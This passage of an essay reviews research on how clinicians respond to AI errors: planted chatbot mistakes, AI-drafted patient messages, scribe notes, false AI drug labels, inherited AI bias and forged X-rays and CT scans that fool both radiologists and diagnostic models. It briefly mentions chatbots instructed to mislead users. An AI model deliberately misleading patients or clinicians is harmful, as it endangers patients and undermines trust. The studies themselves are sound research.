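These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points instead of 14. Doctors who never looked at ChatGPT were presumably unaffected, so the gap among those who did look would be about 40 points. Both figures are rough, because a doctor who noticed one planted error might, for example, have stopped trusting the sound advice as well.

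The trial suggests that a course on AI is not enough to protect doctors from chatbot errors. The participants had recently studied how to evaluate chatbot output critically and could choose whether to use the chatbot, but the errors still lowered their scores considerably. Because they had all taken the course, the trial can't show whether training helps, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. A later trial tested whether adding a behavioural nudge would protect AI-trained doctors better.

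Qazi and colleagues' trial also had no group without AI. The 14-point difference is between doctors who got good advice and doctors who got bad advice, so it includes the help that the second group missed. We therefore can't tell whether doctors with the faulty chatbot did worse than they would have done alone.

NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap", but the trial didn't test fluency separately, which would have required giving another group the same wrong diagnoses as labels alone. In Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, doctors accepted more than half of the wrong diagnoses, which human experts had written. Fluency probably makes wrong advice more persuasive, but clinicians also accept a lot of wrong advice that wasn't written by a chatbot.

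### Drafts of messages and notes

Doctors can send a chatbot's draft reply to a patient with one click. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well 20 primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed such drafts. Each doctor saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission, and the experimenters checked whether the doctor's edits corrected it.

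In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors each reviewed four faulty drafts and missed two thirds of them on average, or about 53 of 80 in total. Only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90 per cent said the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 per cent said they were safe to use.

Many of the doctors who missed an error had edited the message. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix each faulty draft, and that 35 to 45 per cent of faulty drafts were sent unedited. If that range applies to the individual drafts, seven to nine doctors sent each one unedited, and between four and eight changed the wording but left the error in. Researchers often track how much clinicians edit AI drafts, as *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient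 portals* notes, but on this evidence the amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully a doctor has checked the facts.

The simulation was small, more than a fifth of its drafts were faulty, and it had no comparison with replies that doctors wrote themselves, which also contain mistakes. Doctors seem to be more selective in live use, since the scoping review found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations that compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the AI drafts often missed clinical context. A draft that a doctor ignores can't mislead a patient, but doctors may ignore drafts because they are too long or sound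 wrong, which doesn't guarantee that they would notice a wrong dose in a draft they liked.

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, leaving the doctor to check it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3 per cent of the 565 notes. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The lead author works for Composo, which sells evaluation of AI output and so has an interest in the subject, but the paper is unusually transparent about how much its result depends on the method. The reviewing AI confirmed 9.3 per cent of a sample of suspected errors when given a strict instruction and 79.0 per cent of the same sample when given a lenient one.

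Clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 suspected errors by clinical AI systems. Their agreement was 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In studies of AI-written text, doctors may therefore have seen some of the "missed" errors and thought they didn't matter. This is less of a concern when experimenters plant an unmistakable error, such as a wrong drug.

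How many errors clinicians find also depends on what they have in front of them. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues collected published detection rates:

| Task | Share found |
|---|---|
| Doctors reviewing drafted patient messages (Biro and colleagues) | About a quarter to a third, for both false statements and omissions |
| Clinicians looking for omissions with the source document beside the text | 50.4% |
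| Twelve radiologists looking for missing words that the rest of the report reveals | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that people find more omissions when they can see the original. Using a second AI to check the text doesn't yet solve the problem. Fox and colleagues gave automated checkers pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The checkers did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods found only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2 per cent of intact notes.

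Some pilots in real clinics have had more reassuring results, but they usually count only the errors that doctors report. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford described by epocrates, 11 hospital doctors received AI-written summaries of patients' stays, and the researchers concluded that the safety risk was minimal. If doctors miss two thirds of the errors in a draft, as they did in Biro and colleagues' simulation, their reports will leave out those errors too.

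### Better plans with AI

A larger experiment found that doctors did better work with a chatbot. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases modelled on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to Stanford specialists. The updated paper includes a randomised study of 101 US attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) in general fields such as family and emergency medicine.

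Each physician wrote plans for six cases. For two they could use conventional resources but no AI, for two they had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything, including commercial AI tools. The physicians wrote 606 plans in total, 202 in each condition.

To score the plans, Wu and colleagues had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions for appropriateness and potential harm. A plan lost marks for recommending a harmful action and for leaving out a needed one. Severe errors weighed 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate errors 8 times as much. Precision was the weighted share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall was the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. The final score combined them:

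**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

A plan with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores about 0.64, so a physician couldn't score well by listing only a few safe actions.

Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, although Wu and colleagues describe the gains as modest. The study measured the potential for harm in written plans for care that no patient received, though Wu and colleagues call the result harm reduction. The difference was larger between physicians who used AI and those who did not, but this comparison is weaker evidence because physicians chose whether to use it.

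Wu and colleagues also examined disagreements in 222 cases in which a physician had exchanged messages with GPT-5.4. Physicians often left the AI's appropriate suggestions out of their plans, but they also included appropriate actions that the AI hadn't suggested. Adding all of the AI's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' plans or the AI's answers received alone. Physicians may have thought some of the suggestions too obvious to write down, and the automated grader was strict about actions that a plan only implied.

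This analysis is good evidence of under-reliance, but it counted only appropriate actions, so it can't show how often physicians copied or rejected harmful recommendations.

The physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with an earlier model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. One proposed explanation was that doctors weren't good at prompting, but in the NOHARM study, physicians who sent more messages didn't score higher.

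### How both findings can hold

Qazi and colleagues compared good AI advice with bad, while Wu and colleagues compared access to AI with no access. Their results are compatible because the effect of access depends on how often the AI is wrong.

The earlier formula for net benefit, p × gain − (1 − p) × loss, can illustrate this. Suppose the gain from sound advice is 10 points over a doctor's score when working alone. If scores with sound and faulty advice differ by 28 points, as estimated above for Qazi and colleagues' trial, the loss from faulty advice must be 18 points.

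| Share of advice that is sound | Net effect of AI on the score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −4.0 points |
| 64% | About 0 |
| 95% | +8.6 points |

The 10 points are an assumption, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact number. The same doctors can do worse with an AI than without it if the AI is wrong half the time, and better if it is rarely wrong, even if they are just as likely to follow wrong advice in both cases.

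The kind of error probably matters too. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems working alone, omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Doctors have to reject a wrong diagnosis, but an omitted test does no harm if they would have ordered it anyway. Omissions do harm when doctors assume the answer is complete.

Neither result suggests that doctors can reliably tell good chatbot advice from bad. Doctors in Pakistan did much worse when the advice contained errors, and those in the United States left out advice that would have improved their plans. I suspect the overall benefit in the NOHARM study came mostly from the quality of the AI, and much less from the physicians' skill in judging its advice.

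### What newer models change

Qazi and colleagues' trial used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and its natural error rate doesn't indicate how often current systems make mistakes. The model's age matters less for this trial because the experimenters planted the errors themselves to measure how doctors respond to wrong answers. A newer model wouldn't automatically make doctors better at rejecting them.

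Newer systems make fewer errors, but their error rates vary with the system, the task and the form of the input. On the NOHARM cases, answers from recent models and clinical AI tools had the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 reached 76 per cent accuracy from radiologists' written descriptions of chest images, while GPT-4o reached 27 per cent from the images themselves.

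Rarer errors may be harder to spot, since automation bias tends to grow as a system becomes more accurate. Wu and colleagues add that a trusted answer with something missing looks just like a complete one. None of these experiments varied the error rate to test whether rarer errors are harder to spot.

Even if it is true, better models should still reduce the number of errors that reach patients. If 100 of 1,000 drafted messages contain an error and doctors miss two thirds of them, about 67 faulty messages go out. With a model that makes a tenth as many errors, only 10 would go out even if the doctors caught none.

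The benefit would disappear if the hospital used the better model to send far more messages, or if the remaining errors were much more dangerous. The benefit also depends on errors being accidental. If someone has instructed the assistant to mislead, a more capable model may write a more convincing wrong answer.

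## Why patient outcomes do not correct the mistake

Clinicians who miss an AI system's error in one case might still learn from experience. If the system is often wrong, some of their patients should do worse than expected, and the clinicians should gradually stop trusting it.

A study outside medicine gives some support to this hope. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In one of the experiments, it then argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of. Among students who had been shown the right answer after each question, 67 per cent gave up their correct answer if the chatbot had been right before, compared with 21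 per cent if it had been wrong. Among students who had received no feedback, 38 per cent gave it up if the chatbot had been right and 48 per cent if it had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if someone promptly shows them the right answers. Patient outcomes are weaker feedback because a patient may recover despite bad advice or die despite good advice, so doctors have to compare many patients to tell whether the advice is good. Their own decisions about whom to treat also affect who recovers.

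### Sixty patients with false labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from patient outcomes that an AI system was wrong. They recruited practicing doctors through the online platform Prolific and excluded those who failed attention checks. The first experiment had 105 physicians with an average of about 13 years of experience, and the second had 118 with an average of about 11.

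Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with the same invented disease. An "AI" had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels were false, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The instructions described the drug's effectiveness as still unproven. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

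The correct rating follows from a simple formula, in which P stands for probability:

**effectiveness = P(recovery with treatment) − P(recovery without treatment)**

In Experiment 1 this was 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In Experiment 2 it was 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. Most patients recovered, but the drug had no effect on their recovery.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
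| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Share of "high" patients treated | 0.893 | 0.783 |
| Share of "low" patients treated | 0.557 | 0.368 |
| Average rating for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug to "high" patients far more often and thought it worked better for them. They also thought the useless drug in Experiment 2 worked fairly well for everyone.

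After seeing all 60 patients, the physicians in Experiment 1 rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, although its labels had been worthless. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted how strongly the labels affected their prescribing. Nagendran and colleagues found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour in intensive care doctors.

### How a false label comes to look true

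In Experiment 1, the physicians' own prescribing produced results that seemed to confirm the label. The treatment rates imply roughly these numbers for an average physician:

| Experiment 1 | 30 "high" patients | 30 "low" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Recovered after treatment | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Recovered without treatment | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 |

About 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" patients. More of the "high" patients recover because the label leads physicians to give more of them a drug that works. A physician who remembers only how each group did will still conclude that the AI was right.

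The physicians could have avoided this mistake by comparing the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. About 70 per cent of these patients recovered in each group (18.8 out of 26.8, and 11.7 out of 16.7). Few people make this comparison unprompted, and it requires them to keep several running totals in their heads. A hospital audit that counted recoveries by label without separating treated from untreated patients would make the same mistake.

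Physicians also had far too little evidence of how "high" patients do without the drug, because on average they each left only about three untreated. They split the "low" patients nearly evenly, treating about 17 and leaving about 13 untreated. Their average rating of the drug for this group was 51, which was almost exactly right, so their main error in Experiment 1 was to overrate the drug for "high" patients.

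The "low" patients would still have been harmed. They responded to the drug as well as anyone else, but about five fewer of them recovered than would have if the physicians had treated them as often as the "high" group.

### Believing in a drug that does nothing

The same explanation fails for Experiment 2, because the drug made no difference to recovery. Physicians could treat one group twice as often as the other and still see about 21 of 30 patients recover in each group.

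| Experiment 2 | 30 "high" patients | 30 "low" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Recovered after treatment | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Recovered without treatment | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries | 21.0 | 21.0 |

A physician saw about 16 treated patients recover in the "high" group and about 8 in the "low" group. Someone who judges the drug by that count will think it works, and that it works better for the "high" group.

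Psychologists call this an illusion of causality, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review two decades of their own experiments on it in *Illusions of causality*. The illusion is strongest when the outcome is common and people often take the action that supposedly causes it, because the two then often coincide by chance. Back pain, for example, often goes away on its own, and many people credit whatever they tried last.

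To see through the illusion, people need to pay attention to patients who recover without the drug. In Experiment 2, the average physician withheld the drug from about 19 "low" patients and saw about 13 of them recover. That should have suggested that most patients got better by themselves, yet the physicians still rated the drug at 47.2 for this group.

Physicians who treated more "low" patients also tended to rate the drug as more effective for them (a correlation of 0.57 in Experiment 2). Frequent use may have strengthened the illusion, or physicians who already believed in the drug may have prescribed it more often.

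Experiments that change how often people use a treatment give better evidence about cause. According to *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, people who knew that a useless medicine had side effects used it less often and overestimated it less. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) randomly assigned people without medical training to a tight or an ample budget in an earlier version of the physicians' task. Those with tight budgets gave fewer doses to the supposedly less sensitive patients and then rated the drug as less effective for those patients.

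That earlier study also suggests that a label can influence judgement directly. When the drug worked and the budget was ample, volunteers treated both groups of patients at similar rates, so their prescribing could not have made the label look true. They still thought the drug worked better for the patients labelled highly sensitive. The researchers did not present these labels as coming from an AI, so the physicians' mistake may reflect a general trust in official-looking categories.

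More experience may not help either. In Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro's *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (2019), 150 psychology students judged the effectiveness of a drug when 75 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Students who saw 288 patients before giving a rating thought the drug about as effective as students who had seen 48. But some students had to estimate, after every 48 patients, how many people would recover with and without the drug. After 288 patients, these students rated the drug at 44 out of 100, against 55 for students who had answered the questions only once. The repeated questions probably drew attention to recoveries without the drug, though these students' ratings were still well above the correct answer of zero.

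### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

A hospital can switch off an AI system when it discovers a fault, but its staff may already have learned the system's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this in three experiments. The participants were 169 psychology students in the first experiment and 199 and 197 online volunteers in the other two, none of them recruited as clinicians.

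The participants judged whether images of fictitious tissue, made up of dark and light cells, showed a disease. They first practised a clear rule, such as "diseased if most of the cells are dark". An "AI" then labelled each image for some participants. In the first two experiments, it was right on 50 of 60 images but always wrong on the ten with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones. The AI was therefore systematically biased, and anyone who looked carefully could see its mistakes.

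In the first experiment, people with the AI misclassified 2.2 of these ten images on average, against 0.7 for people working alone. The other two experiments added a second phase in which some participants lost or gained the AI's help. The table shows how often they misclassified this type of image:

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
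| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, errors fell by about half when the AI was removed, but people who had used it still made more than three times as many as those who never had. In Experiment 3, errors did not fall significantly. Doing the task alone first didn't protect people either, since they made as many errors once they had the AI as those who started with it.

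The participants may have needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from its labels. Their answers on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells favour the second explanation. The AI had never labelled such images, and the original rule gave no answer for them. In Experiment 3, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five such images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it.

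Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes, but people can know roughly how often a system fails without knowing which of its answers to reject. In Experiment 2, 58 per cent of those who had used the AI reported noticing errors, as did 80.7 per cent of participants in Experiment 3. In a follow-up study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), warnings reduced the effect. Students who had received no warning estimated on average that the AI was wrong 22 per cent of the time, close to the true figure of 17 per cent, but they still misclassified 29 per cent of the images on which it was wrong.

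The second phase came straight after the first, so these experiments can't show whether the errors would last for weeks. Doctors' training and experience might also make them harder to mislead than volunteers who have just learned a rule about coloured cells.

One case from a real clinic suggests that clinicians can absorb an AI's judgement. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Toronto children's hospital who treated children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. Researchers were running an AI model in a "silent trial", making predictions about real patients that were not used in their care. Rickard began to anticipate the model's predictions, and over three years the share of these children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80 to 58 per cent.

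This evidence comes from a single clinician, and other things could have changed over three years, although the hospital reports no other changes to her practice. The hospital sees the change as a possible improvement because it spared children an invasive test. But a clinician who unconsciously learns from a good model could presumably learn from a biased one in the same way.

### Was it reasonable to trust the label?

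Vinas and colleagues raise an important objection to their own conclusion. Following the AI's label could have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug and had no patient histories. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, partly because the people who design such systems usually have more data than any one doctor. The researchers hadn't told the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and many may have assumed that someone had.

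They reply that the physicians' ratings of the drug, at least, should have reflected the recoveries those physicians had seen. This is more convincing for Experiment 2 than for Experiment 1.

In Experiment 1, an average physician could compare about 27 treated "high" patients with 17 treated "low" ones. With so few patients, chance can produce a large difference in recovery or hide one. The 95 per cent margin of error for that difference is about 28 percentage points, and the physicians rated the drug only 18.5 points higher for "high" patients. A physician who started with good reason to trust the AI could have followed the evidence carefully and still believed in a difference that large.

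In Experiment 2, the evidence against the drug was stronger. Across all labels, an average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug. The margin of error for the drug's effect is about 23 points, but the physicians' ratings for the two groups averaged 57. Deferring to the AI can partly explain these high ratings, because a label of "highly sensitive" implies that the drug works, but it can't justify them, because the instructions had described the drug as unproven.

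Some physicians may have misunderstood the question and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. That percentage was 70, and ratings for "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments. This would make the ratings in Experiment 2 seem less irrational, but it wouldn't explain why ratings for "low" patients were lower, since treated "low" patients recovered just as often. A doctor who judged real drugs this way would also prescribe some that don't work.

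The experiments therefore give good evidence that physicians can see a drug fail and still believe it works. They give weaker evidence that physicians unreasonably ignored proof that the AI was wrong, because 60 patients were not enough to prove it. This is still worrying, because even a careful doctor could see dozens of patients without getting enough evidence to reject a false label.

### Feedback in real hospitals

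The physicians in these experiments had much better feedback than most doctors get. They saw 60 patients in a row with the same disease, had only one drug to consider and learned every outcome within seconds, even for patients they hadn't treated. Hospital doctors see other kinds of patients in between and may wait months for a result. Their patients often receive several treatments at once, and many never come back.

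Sometimes following the AI's advice prevents clinicians from getting the feedback that would show it was wrong. Suppose a biased model leads clinicians to believe that a certain group of children rarely needs a kidney scan. If they stop ordering scans for those children, they stop seeing the results that would reveal the error. The damage may appear years later at another hospital, where nobody will connect it to the model.

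Jones and colleagues similarly argue that feedback on advice in general may arrive late, depend on many other causes or never come, and that people usually ask an AI about things they don't already know. Students in their first experiment received immediate feedback, but after the chatbot had been wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded 61 per cent of them on a final question about which they were unsure. They recognised that it was often wrong but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

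Better feedback might still make clinicians better at using AI than most experiments suggest. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI in many fields. Only ten had any condition in which participants learned the correct answers. Humans and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone in studies with feedback, and slightly worse in studies without it. The evidence for this difference was tentative, and because none of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, other differences between them could explain it.

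Immediate feedback didn't stop clinicians from relying on faulty AI advice in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot study, but the AI's errors followed no pattern they could have learned. If a model always fails on the same kind of patient, clinicians should find its errors easier to anticipate, provided they see enough of those patients and find out what was really wrong with them.

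## Whether radiologists can spot fabricated and altered images

A radiologist can reject an AI's wrong diagnosis when the scan shows something else, but only if the scan is genuine. If someone has forged it, even a careful radiologist may describe the image accurately and still be wrong about the patient.

A forged scan can be wholly synthetic, meaning that software generated all of it and no such patient exists, or it can be a real patient's scan in which someone has added or removed a finding, such as a tumour. A wholly synthetic image may contain mistakes anywhere and may not match the supposed patient's earlier scans. An altered scan is authentic outside a small area, so there is much less to notice.

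People could use forged scans to fake an injury for an insurance claim or to cause a patient to receive the wrong treatment. The second danger may be mostly in the future. The radiology researcher Mickael Tordjman said that hackers have been trying to steal patients' data and could later start inserting false data (Blum, *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, 2026).

### X-rays of patients who don't exist

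Tordjman and colleagues published the best-known test of wholly synthetic images in *Radiology* in March 2026. Their 17 radiologists came from 12 centres in the United States, France, Germany, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. The radiologists read 264 X-rays, half of them real. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 77 of the fakes, which showed various parts of the body, and RoentGen, a Stanford model for chest X-rays, generated the other 55.

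| Stage | What the radiologists knew | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about fakes | 77 real, 77 from GPT-4o | 7 of 17 radiologists reported AI-generated images |
| 2 | Some images were synthetic | The same set | 75% of images sorted correctly (95% confidence interval 68 to 81) |
| 3 | Some images were synthetic | 55 real, 55 from RoentGen | 70% of images sorted correctly (62 to 78) |

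In the first stage, the radiologists rated the technical quality of each image and gave a diagnosis. The experimenters also asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 said the set contained AI-generated images, which is the source of the widely repeated 41 per cent figure.

The 41 per cent figure is the share of radiologists who reported that any of the images came from an AI, not the share of fakes they caught. JUCM, an urgent care journal, wrongly describes it as the share who thought the AI-generated images were of poor technical quality. With only 17 radiologists, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 64 per cent. Still, ten specialists looked at 77 fakes without reporting that any came from an AI. Many had probably never considered the possibility, since Blum reports that 76 per cent of the group didn't know ChatGPT could produce realistic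 X-rays.

Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, their individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58 to 92 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the RoentGen set, RSNA's release gives 62 to 78 per cent as the range of individual scores, but the study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, gives the same numbers as a confidence interval for the average. The range of individual scores was therefore probably wider than the release suggests.

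*Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that the most common sign of a fake was bone that looked too smooth, with an outer layer of even thickness, which the radiologists named in 47 per cent of cases. They named uniform grain in 35 per cent and slightly unnatural soft tissue in 30 per cent. Tordjman also mentions very straight spines, overly symmetrical lungs and clean fractures that often cross only one side of the bone. Years of practice made no measurable difference to detection, but specialists in bones and joints did significantly better than other radiologists, which makes sense if many of the signs are in the bones.

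According to JUCM, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92 per cent accurate on both fake and real images. For a fake, an accurate diagnosis can only mean naming the condition the image shows. A radiologist who correctly identifies a fracture on a synthetic X-ray still gives the patient a false diagnosis. Skill at reading scans therefore doesn't protect against fakes unless the radiologist also doubts where the scan came from.

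Tordjman and colleagues also asked four LLMs to sort the images. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o was right about 85 per cent of the time and GPT-5 about 83 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 60 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5 per cent on the RoentGen set. All four models are now old, but the results suggest that a good score on one generator's images doesn't guarantee a good score on another's.

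### Missed fakes and false alarms

Two readers who are both 75 per cent accurate can make very different mistakes. One may trust most images and miss many fakes, while the other is suspicious and calls many real images fake. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that a reader calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real images that a reader calls fake. Instead of the false-alarm rate, many papers report specificity, which is 100 per cent minus that rate.

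Two studies from July 2026 report both figures. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists judge 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones made with newer OpenAI and Google models. Half of the fakes were wholly synthetic, and half were based on a real X-ray of a healthy person. Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh tested 182 radiologists, but on only 20 synthetic and 10 real images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports their results.

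| Study and type of fake | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, wholly synthetic | 56.1% | 7.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, based on a real X-ray | 34.0% | 7.6% |
| Cronshaw and Williams, several types of scan | 75.0% | 16.6% |

The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study tended to accept images as real. Four in five of the images they saw were fake, but they labeled fewer than two in five as fake. They had not been told the proportion, and they may have found it hard to believe that so many were fake.

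The radiologists' accuracy also seems lower than in Tordjman and colleagues' study. If real and fake images counted equally, they would have scored 68.7 per cent, compared with 75 and 70 per cent in the earlier study. Better image generators could explain the difference, but so could the choice of radiologists or diseases. The radiologists caught 55.2 per cent of fakes that showed a collapsed lung, the highest rate for any disease, and 39.1 per cent of those that showed pneumonia, the lowest.

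In the Edinburgh study, radiologists judged X-rays correctly 91 per cent of the time and ultrasound images 88 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for MRI and 70 per cent for CT. Because the study used only 30 images, one or two unusually good fakes could account for much of this gap. Only 24 per cent of the radiologists recognised the most convincing fake, a CT scan of a head. Radiologists did slightly better on images from their own specialty (80.7 against 76.9 per cent).

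Radiologists are much better at spotting a fake when they have a real image to compare it with. Wang and colleagues took the fakes that each radiologist had missed among those based on real X-rays, and showed each one again beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake in 79.1 per cent of pairs for OpenAI's model and 84.4 per cent for Google's. However, they knew that one image in every pair was fake, so guessing would have given 50 per cent. A radiologist in a hospital rarely has a matched real image and wouldn't know that one of the two was fake.

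### Tumours added to and removed from real scans

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues reported the first well-known test of altered scans in *CT-GAN* (2019). They hired three radiologists to diagnose 70 lung CT scans with cancers added or removed and 30 authentic ones. The radiologists, who at first did not know about the tampering, diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the patients with added tumours and called 94 per cent of those with removed tumours healthy.

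The radiologists had done well on the authentic scans, so their mistakes on the altered ones weren't a sign of poor skill. They thought a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. When the experimenters asked whether anything about the scans had looked abnormal, only one radiologist mentioned some noise, near one of the removed tumours. Mirsky and colleagues suggest inattentional blindness as an explanation, in which people concentrating on one task overlook something obvious but unrelated to it.

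The experimenters then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them more scans.

| Type of alteration | Misdiagnosed when unaware | Misdiagnosed when told |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

The results after the warning come from only five scans of each type, each judged by three radiologists. They were wrong in nine of 15 judgements on scans with added tumours and 13 of 15 on scans with removed tumours. The warned radiologists also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their verdicts.

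These forgeries were harder to spot than cruder ones. One of the radiologists later examined ten crude fakes mixed with ten authentic scans and identified all ten fakes, but also called three of the authentic scans fake.

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether five breast radiologists could spot altered mammograms. Their only task was to label each image real, fake or uncertain. They judged 436 images, about half of them fake, then studied 100 real mammograms, each beside its altered version with the differences displayed. Afterward, they judged 440 new images.

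| Radiologist (years in breast imaging) | Fakes recognised before training | Fakes recognised after training | Real images recognised before training | Real images recognised after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The figures give little support to Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the training showed promise. On average, the radiologists recognised 46 per cent of the fakes before training and 49 per cent after it, while their recognition of real images fell from 83 to 78 per cent. Radiologist 2 recognised more of the fakes after training but also mistook more of the real images for fakes (51 per cent, up from 35), and so had become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. Only Radiologist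 3 clearly improved. The training was a single session without a teacher, so a longer, taught course might do better.

Altered scans can also make AI advice wrong. The lung cancer model in Mirsky and colleagues' study misdiagnosed every altered scan. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 69.1 per cent of the alterations caused a breast cancer model to misclassify an image it had originally classified correctly. A radiologist who used such a model for a second opinion would often get a wrong diagnosis that seemed to confirm the altered image but was based on it.

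### Why a warning helps with some fakes more than others

In the CT study, the warning cut misdiagnoses of added tumours by 39 percentage points and of removed tumours by only seven. This may be because radiologists are already looking for tumours, so they notice an added one and, if they know about tampering, can check whether it looks natural. To detect a removed tumour, they would have to search hundreds of image slices of both lungs for a patch of healthy-looking tissue that isn't quite right. Doctors who review a chatbot's text have a similar problem with omissions.

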